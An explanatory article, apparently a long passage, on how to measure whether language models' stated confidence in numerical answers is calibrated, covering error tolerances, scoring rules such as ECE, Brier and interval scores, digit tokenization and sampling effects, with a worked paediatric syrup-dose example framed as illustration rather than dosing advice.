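# Calibration of numerical claims in language model outputs

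## What it means for a stated number to be calibrated

A *numerical claim* is a statement in a language model's output that gives a specific quantity, such as a dose, distance, price or total. Models state these quantities in the same fluent prose whether they are right or wrong, so a reader who cannot check a figure has to rely largely on how sure the model says it is. *Calibration* is the agreement between this stated confidence and how often the model is right. If a model says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers and eighty are correct, it is well calibrated at that level of confidence. If only fifty are correct, it is overconfident.

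A numerical answer can be wrong by a little or a lot, as a dose of children's syrup illustrates (the figures are not dosing advice). If a child weighs 18 kg, the dose is 15 mg per kg, and the syrup contains 24 mg per mL, the child needs 18 × 15 = 270 mg, which is 270 ÷ 24 = 11.25 mL. Rounding too early might give 11 mL. Treating the child's weight in pounds (39.7) as kilograms gives about 25 mL, and moving the decimal point one place to the right gives 112.5 mL.

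| Answer | Slip | Relative error | Error in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 mL | rounding | 2.2% | −0.01 |
| 24.8 mL | pounds taken for kilograms | 120% | +0.34 |
| 112.5 mL | decimal point one place right | 900% | +1 |
| 1.125 mL | decimal point one place left | 90% | −1 |

Hospital staff make these mistakes too. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) covers 1,291 reports from Pennsylvania, 300 of which involved confusion between pounds and kilograms. In one case, staff recorded a 55.7 lb patient's weight as 55.7 kg and gave 1,100 mg of the anti-seizure drug phenobarbital instead of the correct 505 mg. They then had to put the patient on a ventilator. In another, a nurse changed a premature infant's recorded weight from 0.58 kg to 6 kg, and the infant's heart slowed dangerously while receiving roughly ten times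 the correct dose of potassium chloride.

A wrong number lies at some distance from the truth, and that distance often matters more than the fact that the number is wrong. When a model credits a novel to the wrong author, there is no agreed scale on which one wrong author is closer to the truth than another. Exact-match marking ignores the distance between numbers, so 11 mL and 112.5 mL both score zero. The answers in two published charts would also score zero. HSE's *Weight-based Dosing of Paracetamol in Children* (2024), a chart for prescribers in Ireland, uses the same dose per kilogram and the same strength of syrup, and gives 11.3 mL for a child of 18 kg. Healthify's *Paracetamol dosing chart and timing*, from New Zealand, gives 10.5 mL for children of 17 to 18 kg.

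### How far off is too far

The usual repair is a *tolerance*, which fixes how far an answer may lie from the reference value and still count as correct. Most tolerances apply to the relative error, where *a* is the answer and *r* the reference value:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{|a - r|}{|r|}$$

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) accepts a relative error of up to 5%, measured after unit conversion, so 0.01125 litres counts as 11.25 mL. Under that rule, 11 mL and the Irish chart both pass. The New Zealand chart is off by 6.7% and fails, but it would pass if the limit were 10%.

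Mathematics can't determine which of these tolerances is right for a dose, but the accuracy of measuring devices offers some guidance. *Quality of measuring devices enclosed with paediatric oral liquid dosage forms*, a study of the cups, spoons and droppers packed with children's antimicrobials in Sri Lanka, treats a deviation within 10% as no error, 11 to 20% as mild and anything above that as moderate. Only 12 of the 44 devices came within 10% of a 2.5 mL target, so requiring a model to be correct to a hundredth of a millilitre demands more precision than most of them can provide.

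Whether a given level of confidence is justified also depends on the tolerance. *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors* reports a trial of simulated resuscitations of children in which the group using conventional methods gave 260 doses. Of these, 134 deviated from the correct dose, 94 of them by more than 10%, so 48.5% of the doses were exactly right and 63.8% were right to within 10%. If the staff had said they were 64% sure of every dose, their confidence would have matched their accuracy almost perfectly with a 10% tolerance, but they would have been overconfident by more than 15 points if only exact doses counted as correct. A claim that a model is "calibrated on numbers" therefore can't be interpreted without a stated tolerance.

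A single cut-off still treats all errors beyond it alike. *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of engineering calculations for mobile networks, instead gives full credit for a relative error within 1%, 0.9 within 5%, 0.7 within 10% and nothing beyond that. The 11 mL answer would earn 0.9. The answers of 25 mL and 112.5 mL would both earn nothing, which is fair as a mark but doesn't distinguish a doubled dose from a tenfold one. *WirelessBench* addresses this by flagging unit mix-ups and order-of-magnitude slips as a separate class, which made up 23% of all errors in its tests. The best model tested without tools was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the share may well differ for current models.

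Relative error has a further defect, visible in the last two rows of the table. A dose ten times too large has a relative error of 900%, and a dose ten times too small only 90%. In fact no positive answer that is too small can ever reach 100%, however absurd. Measuring the error on a logarithmic scale removes the lopsidedness:

$$\text{log error} = \log_{10}\frac{a}{r}$$

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a tenfold overdose scores +1, a tenfold underdose −1, a doubling +0.30 and a halving −0.30. The scale suits quantities that span many orders of magnitude, such as populations or astronomical distances, but it is undefined for zero and negative values. Relative error is also undefined when the reference value is zero, so graders who use it have to use the plain difference in that case.

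### Where the number comes from

A model may have *read* a number it states in text the user supplied, *recalled* it from training, *calculated* it from other numbers, or *estimated* it because no exact value was available. The syrup answer can involve all four. The model reads the child's weight in the parent's message, recalls the 15 mg per kg, and calculates the 270 mg and the 11.25 mL. If the parent gives only the child's age, the model has to estimate the weight from it.

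The possible errors in a number depend on where the model got it. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists miscounting, miscopying a number, substituting one number for another, and inventing one as forms of numerical error in language models. Miscopying is a reading error, miscounting is a calculation error, and invention occurs when a model should have recalled a value or indicated that it had none.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of the field, draws a related distinction between understanding what a written number stands for and correctly carrying out a procedure such as long addition. The first ability includes knowing that 0.5, ½ and 50% are the same value and that 9.9 is larger than 9.11. A model may have either ability without the other. Ni also reports that scores on isolated numerical exercises do not reliably predict how well a model finds and uses numbers in a passage.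 Good calibration on arithmetic is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on recalled doses, and a single score for "numbers" can hide the difference.

Uncertainty from several sources also compounds. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time when it reads a weight, 95% when it recalls a dose per kilogram and 98% when it does the arithmetic. If the errors are independent, the final volume is right about 92% of the time (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98). A model that reports only its confidence in the arithmetic will be overconfident about the final volume.

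Marking rules should depend on where a number comes from, and some do. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) requires exact years and whole-number counts but allows a small margin for derived ratios, percentages and rounded decimals. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of recalled facts, sets a separate margin for each numerical question. Estimates need the widest margins, because even a good guess at how many piano tuners work in a city may be right only to the nearest power of ten.

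### How a model can show doubt

A model can attach a percentage to its answer ("90% sure"), use a hedge word ("probably 11 mL"), give a range ("10 to 12 mL"), round ("about 11 mL"), or abstain, which includes saying that information is missing ("I need the child's weight"). Some of these signals give a reader much more information than others.

Percentages are the easiest to score, and most research uses them, but what they refer to is ambiguous. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the confidence a model states before reasoning from the confidence it states after answering. The first should predict how often the model would solve the question over many attempts, and the second whether this particular answer, such as 11.25 mL, is correct.

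*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) raises a more basic objection to percentages. It argues that a stated percentage is just more generated text, since the model has learned how people talk about being sure but not how often they turn out to be right. This seems a fair description of an untrained habit, but it does not show that the habit is fixed. Finlay and colleagues halved the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, compared with the best method that asks for confidence only once.

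Hedge words are much vaguer than numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Listeners also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more serious. Models often leave hedges out. In a March 2025 test cited in the same paper, ChatGPT had to identify news articles from snippets. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that when models do hedge, their hedges do not reliably track their internal confidence.

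Only numerical claims can convey precision through rounding. People say "50" to mean roughly 50, often because they do not know the exact value, whereas "52" implies that the speaker has counted. Similarly, "11.25 mL" implies more precision than "about 11 mL".

Models seem not to share the convention. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found that people lean slightly towards reading sharp numbers such as 51 dollars as exact, whereas the models leaned strongly towards reading round numbers as exact. *CogGym* (2026) repeated one of the tasks with newer models. After reading that a laptop cost 51 dollars, people put about 19% of their probability on exactly 51, allowing for a loose report or a joke. GPT-5.2 put about 80% there and Gemini 100%. Claude Opus sometimes put 90–95% there and sometimes spread its probability evenly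 over every price offered. These experiments test how models interpret numbers, and a model might still round sensibly when it writes them. But readers shouldn't take a model's round figure as a sign of uncertainty without evidence that the model rounds for that reason.

### Scoring stated confidence

Once numerical answers are marked correct or incorrect under a tolerance, the standard calibration measures for factual questions apply to them. Let $p_i$ be the confidence stated for answer $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

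The commonest measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts the *n* answers into bins by confidence, so that one bin might hold every answer with a confidence between 80% and 90%. In each bin $B_m$ the evaluator takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

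Zero is perfect. The *Brier score* skips the bins and takes the squared gap for each answer, so lower is again better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Neither formula directly asks whether the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. That ability is *discrimination*, and its usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The name is forbidding but the meaning is plain. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random: AUROC, as *Bits or permutations?* (2026) explains it, is the probability that the model was surer of the correct one. With *i* drawn from the correct answers and *j* from the wrong ones, and ties counting half,

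$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_i > p_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_i = p_j)$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

Discrimination has to be measured separately because a model can have a perfect ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, two hypothetical models each answer 100 dose questions and get 60 right. Model A's stated confidence is 60% on every question. Model B's is 90% on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right.

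| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (always 60%) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model B (90% or 30%) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

All of Model A's answers fall into a single bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the gap between them is zero. But its correct and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so a pharmacist couldn't use confidence to decide which doses to recheck. With Model B, the pharmacist could catch 35 of the 40 errors by rechecking the 50 low-confidence doses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about constant confidence in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, as do Finlay and colleagues.

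Real models come close to Model A. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the model Jais had a small ECE after a standard correction because its confidence was close to its average accuracy on almost every question. Its AUROC was between 0.579 and 0.600, little better than chance. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several confidence signals on 842 questions and found that the choice of measure reversed their ranking. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than a consensus signal taken from the model's behaviour (0.033 against 0.068), but the consensus signal separated right from wrong answers about twice as well and had the better Brier score.

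Training can also improve a model's calibration while making its stated confidence worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to state its confidence more accurately, its ECE on general reasoning tests outside its training domain fell from 46.9% to 25.5%, but its AUROC also fell, from 65.7% to 61.2%.

AUROC has the opposite blind spot. A model that says "99% sure" when right and "98% sure" when wrong has a perfect AUROC and is wildly overconfident about its errors. The Brier score responds to both faults, but it also moves with plain accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the formula for a model with constant confidence *q* and accuracy *a*:

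$$\text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

A model that always says "90% sure" has a Brier score of 0.33 and an ECE of 0.30 if 60% of its answers are right. If 80% are right, its Brier score falls to 0.17 and its ECE to 0.10. So a model that knows fewer distances than capitals will look worse calibrated on distances, even if it expresses confidence in the same way on both. A fair comparison between questions about numbers and questions about names has to report accuracy and AUROC alongside the calibration error, or match the two sets of questions for difficulty.

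### Scoring a range

A range avoids the quarrel over tolerance, because the model states its own margin. The *nominal level* is the share of true values that the ranges ought to contain, such as 90%. *Coverage* is the share they do contain:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{ranges that contain the true value}}{\text{all ranges}}$$

If a model's 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time, they are too narrow and the model is overconfident.

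Coverage is as easy as ECE to satisfy with uninformative answers. A model could reach 90% coverage on questions about distances on Earth by answering "0 to 21,000 km" to nine out of ten and "exactly 1 km" to the tenth. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) addresses this by stating that ranges should be as narrow as possible while still covering the right share of outcomes.

The *interval score* combines the two. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for a range with nominal level 1 − α:

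$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}(y > u)$$

Here the range runs from *l* to *u*, *y* is the true value, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The score is the width of the range plus, if the range misses the true value, 2/α times the size of the miss. Lower scores are better. At the 90% level, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. Suppose the true distance between two towns is 105 km. The range 100 to 110 km contains it and scores its width, 10. The range 50 to 200 km also contains it but scores 150. The range 60 to 80 km is only 20 km wide, but it misses by 25 km, so it scores 20 + 20 × 25 = 520.

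The multiplier 2/α gives a model its best expected score when it reports a range that matches its actual beliefs. Raising the upper end of the range by 1 km always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 2/α if the truth lies further up. The two effects balance when the chance of the truth lying above the range is α/2, or 5% at the 90% level. The same holds at the lower end. The expected score is therefore lowest for the range that leaves out 5% on each side according to the model's beliefs, and reporting a narrower or wider range doesn't improve it. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

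The interval score penalizes a miss in proportion to its distance from the interval, a choice that can be disputed. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190, far above what either had suggested. The forecast with values nearer to 190 did better under a score from the same family as the interval score. The other did better under the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, because it was more spread out and gave 190 a slightly higher probability. They allow that the logarithmic score may suit cases where one badly misguided forecast could do serious harm. Doses can be such a case, since the harm from an overdose need not grow in proportion to its size.

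The score is also in the units of the quantity, so in an average over mixed questions, one poor range for the distance to the Moon would outweigh a thousand good ranges for distances between towns. Taking logarithms first solves this. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) do so in *LLMs are Overconfident* by having models give their ranges in powers of ten. The three ranges for the 105 km journey then score about 0.04, 0.60 and 2.49. Their order is unchanged, and missing by a given factor now carries the same penalty for a dose as for a distance.

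## How a language model produces a number

A language model writes a number the way it writes a word, one *token* at a time. A token is a piece of text that the model reads or writes in one step. Software splits the prompt into tokens. The model turns them into a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and uses it to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The number ends when the sampler picks something other than a digit or a decimal point, such as a space or "mL".

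### Single digits and groups of three

How many tokens a number takes depends on the model. GPT-3, from 2020, used byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring pieces of text. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that this handled numbers haphazardly, so 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. To make this more consistent, some later developers gave each digit its own token. Others gave a token to every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three from the left.

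| Number | One token per digit | Up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1 / 2 / 5 | 125 |
| 1250 | 1 / 2 / 5 / 0 | 125 / 0 |
| 12.5 | 1 / 2 / . / 5 | 12 / . / 5 |
| 8302080 | 8 / 3 / 0 / 2 / 0 / 8 / 0 | 830 / 208 / 0 |

Models still differ in how many digits they put in a token. Qwen models and the early Llama models use one digit per token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models use groups of up to three. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash among the single-digit models. For two Claude models, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found that the token count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on, which suggests groups of three from the left. This evidence is indirect because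 Anthropic's interface returns only estimated token counts.

Grouping from the left makes a token's place value depend on how long the number turns out to be, as *IGC* (2025) describes for Llama 3.1 8B. The token "125" stands for 125 in the first row of the table and for 1,250 in the second.

Singh and Strouse measured how the direction in which digits are grouped affects arithmetic. They had the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add numbers of seven to nine digits, with and without commas. Commas force the digits to be grouped from the right, as on paper, and they raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators such as "#" worked about as well, so the gain did not come from the models' familiarity with commas.

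Without commas, GPT-3.5 did worst when the sum had more digits than either of the numbers added, getting only 8.25% of these sums right. The first three digits of its answers were correct, but the fourth, where the second token begins, was almost always wrong. An error that starts at the fourth digit changes the answer by less than 1%, so nearly all of these wrong answers would fall within a 5% tolerance. The number of carries made no clear difference in the other sums.

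### From token probabilities to a quantity

An evaluator who wants to know how probable a model finds a particular number has to combine the probabilities of its tokens. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, gives the formula for a whole number *n*:

$$P(n) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}(n)} \Bigl[\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, v_{<i})\Bigr] \times P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

The probability that a model writes a number as a particular sequence of tokens is the product of each token's probability, given the tokens before it, and the probability that the number ends there. Without that last factor, the probability for 12 would also include 120 and 1,200, which begin with the same digits. Different token sequences can spell the same number, for instance with and without a leading space, so the number's total probability is the sum over those sequences.

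Even a correct value of *P*(*n*) doesn't measure how far apart the likely answers are. For example, a model that writes numbers one digit at a time could give equal probability to 95 and 105 km for one question, and to 12.5 and 125 mL for another, where the two answers differ by a factor of ten.

| Possible answers | First token | Second token | Third token | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
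| 95 or 105 km | "9" 50%, "1" 50% | certain | certain | 1.1 |
| 12.5 or 125 mL | "1" 100% | "2" 100% | "." 50%, "5" 50% | 10 |

The model appears uncertain from the first digit of the distance, although the two answers are close. If the true distance is 100 km, both are within 5% of it. For the dose, the model appears certain until the decimal point, where one token determines whether the patient gets ten times as much. Averaging the token probabilities makes the problem worse, because "12.5", which has the dangerous alternative, scores 87.5% while "95" scores 75%.

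Tokens that hold up to three digits have the same problem with different numbers. A model unsure between 12.5 and 125 would show that uncertainty in the first token, because "12" and "125" are different tokens. But 125 and 1250 both begin with "125", so uncertainty between them would appear only in the next token, when the model either stopped or added a zero. Some specialized systems avoid this by writing the number's size first. The system in *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) writes 72.5 as a sign, then an exponent of −1, then the digits 725.

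A model can also split its probability among different ways of writing the same quantity. It might put 40% on "500 mg", 35% on "0.5 g" and 10% on "half a gram", which gives the quantity 85% in total even though no single wording gets more than 40%. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) addresses the general form of this problem by raising the odds of a token to allow for the other valid continuations. For quantities, a more direct solution is to convert the answers to a common unit and add up their probabilities. This requires a list of the ways the model might express the quantity, and the list is rarely complete.

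### Repeated sampling and temperature

An evaluator who uses sampling doesn't need a list. They ask the same question many times, convert the answers to one unit and treat them as a distribution. Suppose 100 attempts at the syrup question give 11.25 mL sixty times, 11 mL twenty-five times, 11.3 mL ten times and 112.5 mL five times. 95% of the answers lie within 10% of 11.25 mL, and 5% are tenfold overdoses. The median is 11.25 mL, but the mean is 16.3 mL, a value the model never gave.

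In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) used this method for numerical prediction with Mixtral, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, usually taking 50 samples and reporting the median and a 95% interval. With Llama-2-7B, their median was closer to the true value than another method's single answer in 78 of 100 trials. They also sorted the examples in the prompt by relevance, so sampling may not account for all of the difference.

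They also computed distributions directly from the digits. For instance, the probability of a value from 1.0 up to 1.1 is the probability of "1", times the probability of a decimal point after "1", times the probability of "0" after "1.". The results closely matched the sampled distributions. Some corrections applied after an answer build intervals from the logarithms of such probabilities. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) notes that digit tokens can represent almost any distribution over numbers, so a model doesn't have to be overconfident just because it writes numbers as digits.

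Sampling can miss rare errors. If a model misplaces the decimal point in 1% of its answers, a sample of 100 answers will contain no such error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The samples also depend on *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the sampler picks. At temperature *T*, a token with probability $p_i$ gets

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

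A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the more likely tokens, and at zero the sampler always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Ansari stresses that temperature acts on each token rather than on the number as a whole, which can make a large difference. Suppose a model that generates one digit per token assigns 40% to 95 km, 35% to 105 km and 25% to 108 km. The most likely number is 95, but the most likely first digit is "1", at 60%, so greedy decoding produces 105. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of 95 falls to 31%, whereas applying the same temperature to the three complete numbers would raise it to 46%.

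A second common setting, *top-p*, discards the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, the sampler keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If the model has written "12" and the next token is a decimal point with 96% probability or the digit "5" with 4%, the sampler will never write 125, however many samples the evaluator takes. Requeima and colleagues found that both settings had surprisingly little effect on their results, but when the number is a dose, the rare answers may matter most.

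Agreement between samples can also come from training. Ansari computed the probabilities that small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, gave to each number when asked for a random one, and compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained version spread its probability less evenly in all 15 pairs. When choosing from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of about 3%, and the trained version gave it 99.96%. Since 17 is no more correct than any other number in that range, a hundred identical samples would show only that the model consistently produces 17.

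Gu, De and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that when a model reasons before answering, it may settle on a number during the reasoning. Token probabilities in the final answer would then show little more than how reliably the model copies that number. To measure the real spread of the model's answers, an evaluator has to sample the reasoning afresh each time, which is slow and expensive.

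### Reading the distribution from the hidden state

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, asked whether a model's predictive distribution for a number can be read before the model writes the first digit. They gave Llama-2-7B sequences of 3 to 40 numbers and had it predict the next one. Most of the sequences came from artificial curves with added noise, on scales from 1 to 10,000. They chose this model because it writes each digit as a separate token, so the size of a large number becomes clear only after several tokens.

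For each sequence, they drew 100 samples at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. They then trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts a particular quantity from a language model's hidden states. Its input was the hidden states from the last eight layers of Llama-2-7B at the final prompt token.

An ordinary probe would struggle with numbers of such different sizes, because errors on the largest would dominate its training. Piskorz and colleagues therefore split the task in two. One part of the probe predicts the power of ten, and the other predicts the value after division by that power:

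$$m = \lfloor \log_{10}|y| \rfloor, \qquad r = \frac{y}{10^{m}}$$

For 725, *m* is 2 and *r* is 7.25. Separate probes learned to predict the mean of the samples, their median and the greedy answer. All three got the power of ten right more than 90% of the time. On sequences with values between −1 and 1, the squared error for the mean was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for a baseline that used the sequence's average. The greedy answer was harder to predict, with a squared error of 0.015, perhaps because it depends on the order in which the model generates its digits.

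To recover the spread, they trained a further probe to predict seven *quantiles*, the values below which a given share of the samples fall. The training used the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a predicted quantile *q* and a sample *y*, it is

$$L_\tau(q, y) = \max\bigl(\tau(y - q),\ (1 - \tau)(q - y)\bigr)$$

At the 95% level, the pinball loss is 0.95 for a sample one unit above the prediction and 0.05 for a sample one unit below it. The average loss is lowest when 5% of the samples lie above the prediction. The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses for the two ends of the range, multiplied by 2/α.

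The predicted spread closely followed the spread of the samples. Across the four scales, the probe's 50% intervals contained 48.2% to 52.7% of the samples, its 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3%, and its 95% intervals contained 95.4% to 96.1%.

These figures measure how often the intervals contain the model's own answers, not how often they contain the true values. If a model consistently answers 112.5 mL when the dose is 11.25 mL, a perfect probe will give a narrow interval around 112.5. Piskorz and colleagues also compared the probe's single predictions with the true next values. The probe's squared error was 0.0562, almost the same as the 0.0555 for the mean of the model's samples. But they did not report how often the intervals contained the true values, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's uncertainty was justified.

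The probe results show that much of the information about a number's size is present before the model writes anything. The apparent certainty of "12" before the decimal point may therefore come from the written digits, while the hidden state already represents the uncertainty. The probe was also faster, taking 0.034 seconds per prediction, compared with 1.59 seconds to draw a single sample.

The probe generalised less well to new kinds of data. When it was trained and tested on real series from the same 31 collections, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples. This fell to 82.1% on collections that were not in its training data, and to 67.7% when it was trained only on artificial curves. Piskorz and colleagues got broadly similar results in the main experiments with four other models, including Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, but none had more than about 8 billion parameters. They tested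 only how models continue number sequences, and recalling a dose may work differently.

### When the prompt states the odds

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tests whether token probabilities match the odds implied by numbers in the prompt, which is a different question from whether a model's numerical claims are calibrated. One prompt describes someone drawing a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The probability of "red" should be about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

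The study covered 12 models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27b, with prompts about marbles, everyday chance events and random draws from a range of whole numbers. All were poorly calibrated in this sense. On the first two kinds of prompt, every model did worse than a rule that always gives the more numerous option a 70% probability. The order of the options also affected the results, with GPT-4o-mini often favouring the first option and Llama-3.1-8B the second, whatever the numbers.

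Neither colour is a wrong answer to the marble prompt, so the test doesn't measure accuracy, whereas a numerical claim has a true value. A model that put 99.7% probability on each dose it stated, and was right 99.7% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated on doses. Putting the same probability on one marble colour would fail the marble test. Lovering and colleagues draw this distinction, and their results are not evidence that models are overconfident about doses or distances.

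Later work found the same weakness in newer models. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that models can describe a coin's odds correctly but still produce biased flips when simulating it. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for random values from 15 standard distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten models failed the statistical test on all 15 distributions, and the other passed on one. Gu and colleagues found similar failures in Gemini 3 Pro and the Qwen3 family, and no temperature setting they tested on Qwen3 models fixed them.

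Asking a model to draw a plausible value is therefore a poor substitute for asking the factual question many times. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, had to describe people whose heights averaged 169 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The average heights were only 2 to 4 cm too tall, but the standard deviations were between 0.9 and 5.6 cm.

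## Stated confidence in numbers compared with names, dates and places

Language models don't seem to express more doubt about numbers than about other facts, even where they get the numbers wrong more often. The most direct evidence comes from older models. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine, from GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo down to open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. It mainly used SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 set of 4,326 short questions about mostly obscure facts.

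### Confidence by type of answer

Each model had to give an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini then marked the answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA labels its questions by answer type, and Chhikara compared four types: 1,418 questions about dates, 663 about numbers, 1,041 about people and 427 about places.

| Type of answer | Mean ECE, nine models | GPT-4o: ECE | GPT-4o: share correct | GPT-4o: ECE plus share correct |
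|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Number | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Person | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Place | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Averaged over the nine models, calibration was as poor for numbers as for dates and people, and slightly better for places. GPT-4o had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on every type, and its own error was highest for numbers. The gap between its errors for numbers and dates is large enough to be meaningful, but the gap between numbers and people is too small to mean much with samples of this size.

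The last column gives a rough idea of how sure GPT-4o was. If a model is overconfident in every bin of answers, ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy. If it is underconfident in some bins, ECE is larger than that difference. So in general

$$\text{average confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

and the two sides are equal when the model is overconfident at every level. On that assumption, GPT-4o's average confidence was between 79% and 83% for all four types, while its accuracy ranged from 29% to 44%. Its confidence barely changed with the type of question. This is an inference from the published figures, not something Chhikara measured, and GPT-4o left about 8% of the questions unanswered, which could shift the sums by a few points.

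The same sum gives similar results for the other models. Averaged over all nine, it is 84% for dates, 83% for numbers, and 80% for both people and places. Llama-3-70B has the widest spread, with about 94% for dates and 83% for places, although it got more places than dates right. Places look better calibrated mainly because the models get more of them right.

Confidence falls as questions get harder, but far less than accuracy does. Chhikara also tested the models on two easier sets of questions, FaVIQ and TriviaQA. GPT-4o answered 90% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, 56% of the FaVIQ ones and 35% of the SimpleQA ones. Its average confidence, inferred the same way, was about 97%, 88% and 80%. Between TriviaQA and SimpleQA, accuracy fell by 55 points and confidence by about 17.

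Some of this flatness may come from the prompt. It contained six worked examples, in which well-established facts such as the capital of France had confidence scores between 81 and 91, and a model could have copied that range whether or not it knew the answer. None of the examples had a number as its answer. GPT-4o's confidence could also average 83% on numerical answers and still tend to be higher for correct ones than for wrong ones, a difference ECE doesn't measure.

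In a further test, Chhikara offered the models four options, one of them correct. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29% to 83% on people, but only from 30% to 62% on numbers. Its ECE fell to 0.13 for numbers and to between 0.04 and 0.07 for the other types. Perhaps a half-remembered name stands out among three wrong ones, while four similar numbers all look plausible. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong options, and it may have made the wrong numbers closer to the right answer than the wrong names were.

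### Are numbers harder to recall?

If a model states the same confidence whatever the question, that confidence is most misleading where the model is least accurate. Two studies reached different conclusions about whether this applies to numbers.

In *DefAn*, Rahman, Usman and colleagues (2024) gave about 75,000 prompts to six models that are now old: GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Zephyr. All six had an error rate of 100% on questions about the Australian census. In the public part of the set, GPT-3.5 was wrong on 93% of questions about university rankings, 35% of those about Nobel laureates, 31% of those about conference cities and 10% of those about the Oscars. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models do much worse when the answer is a specific number.

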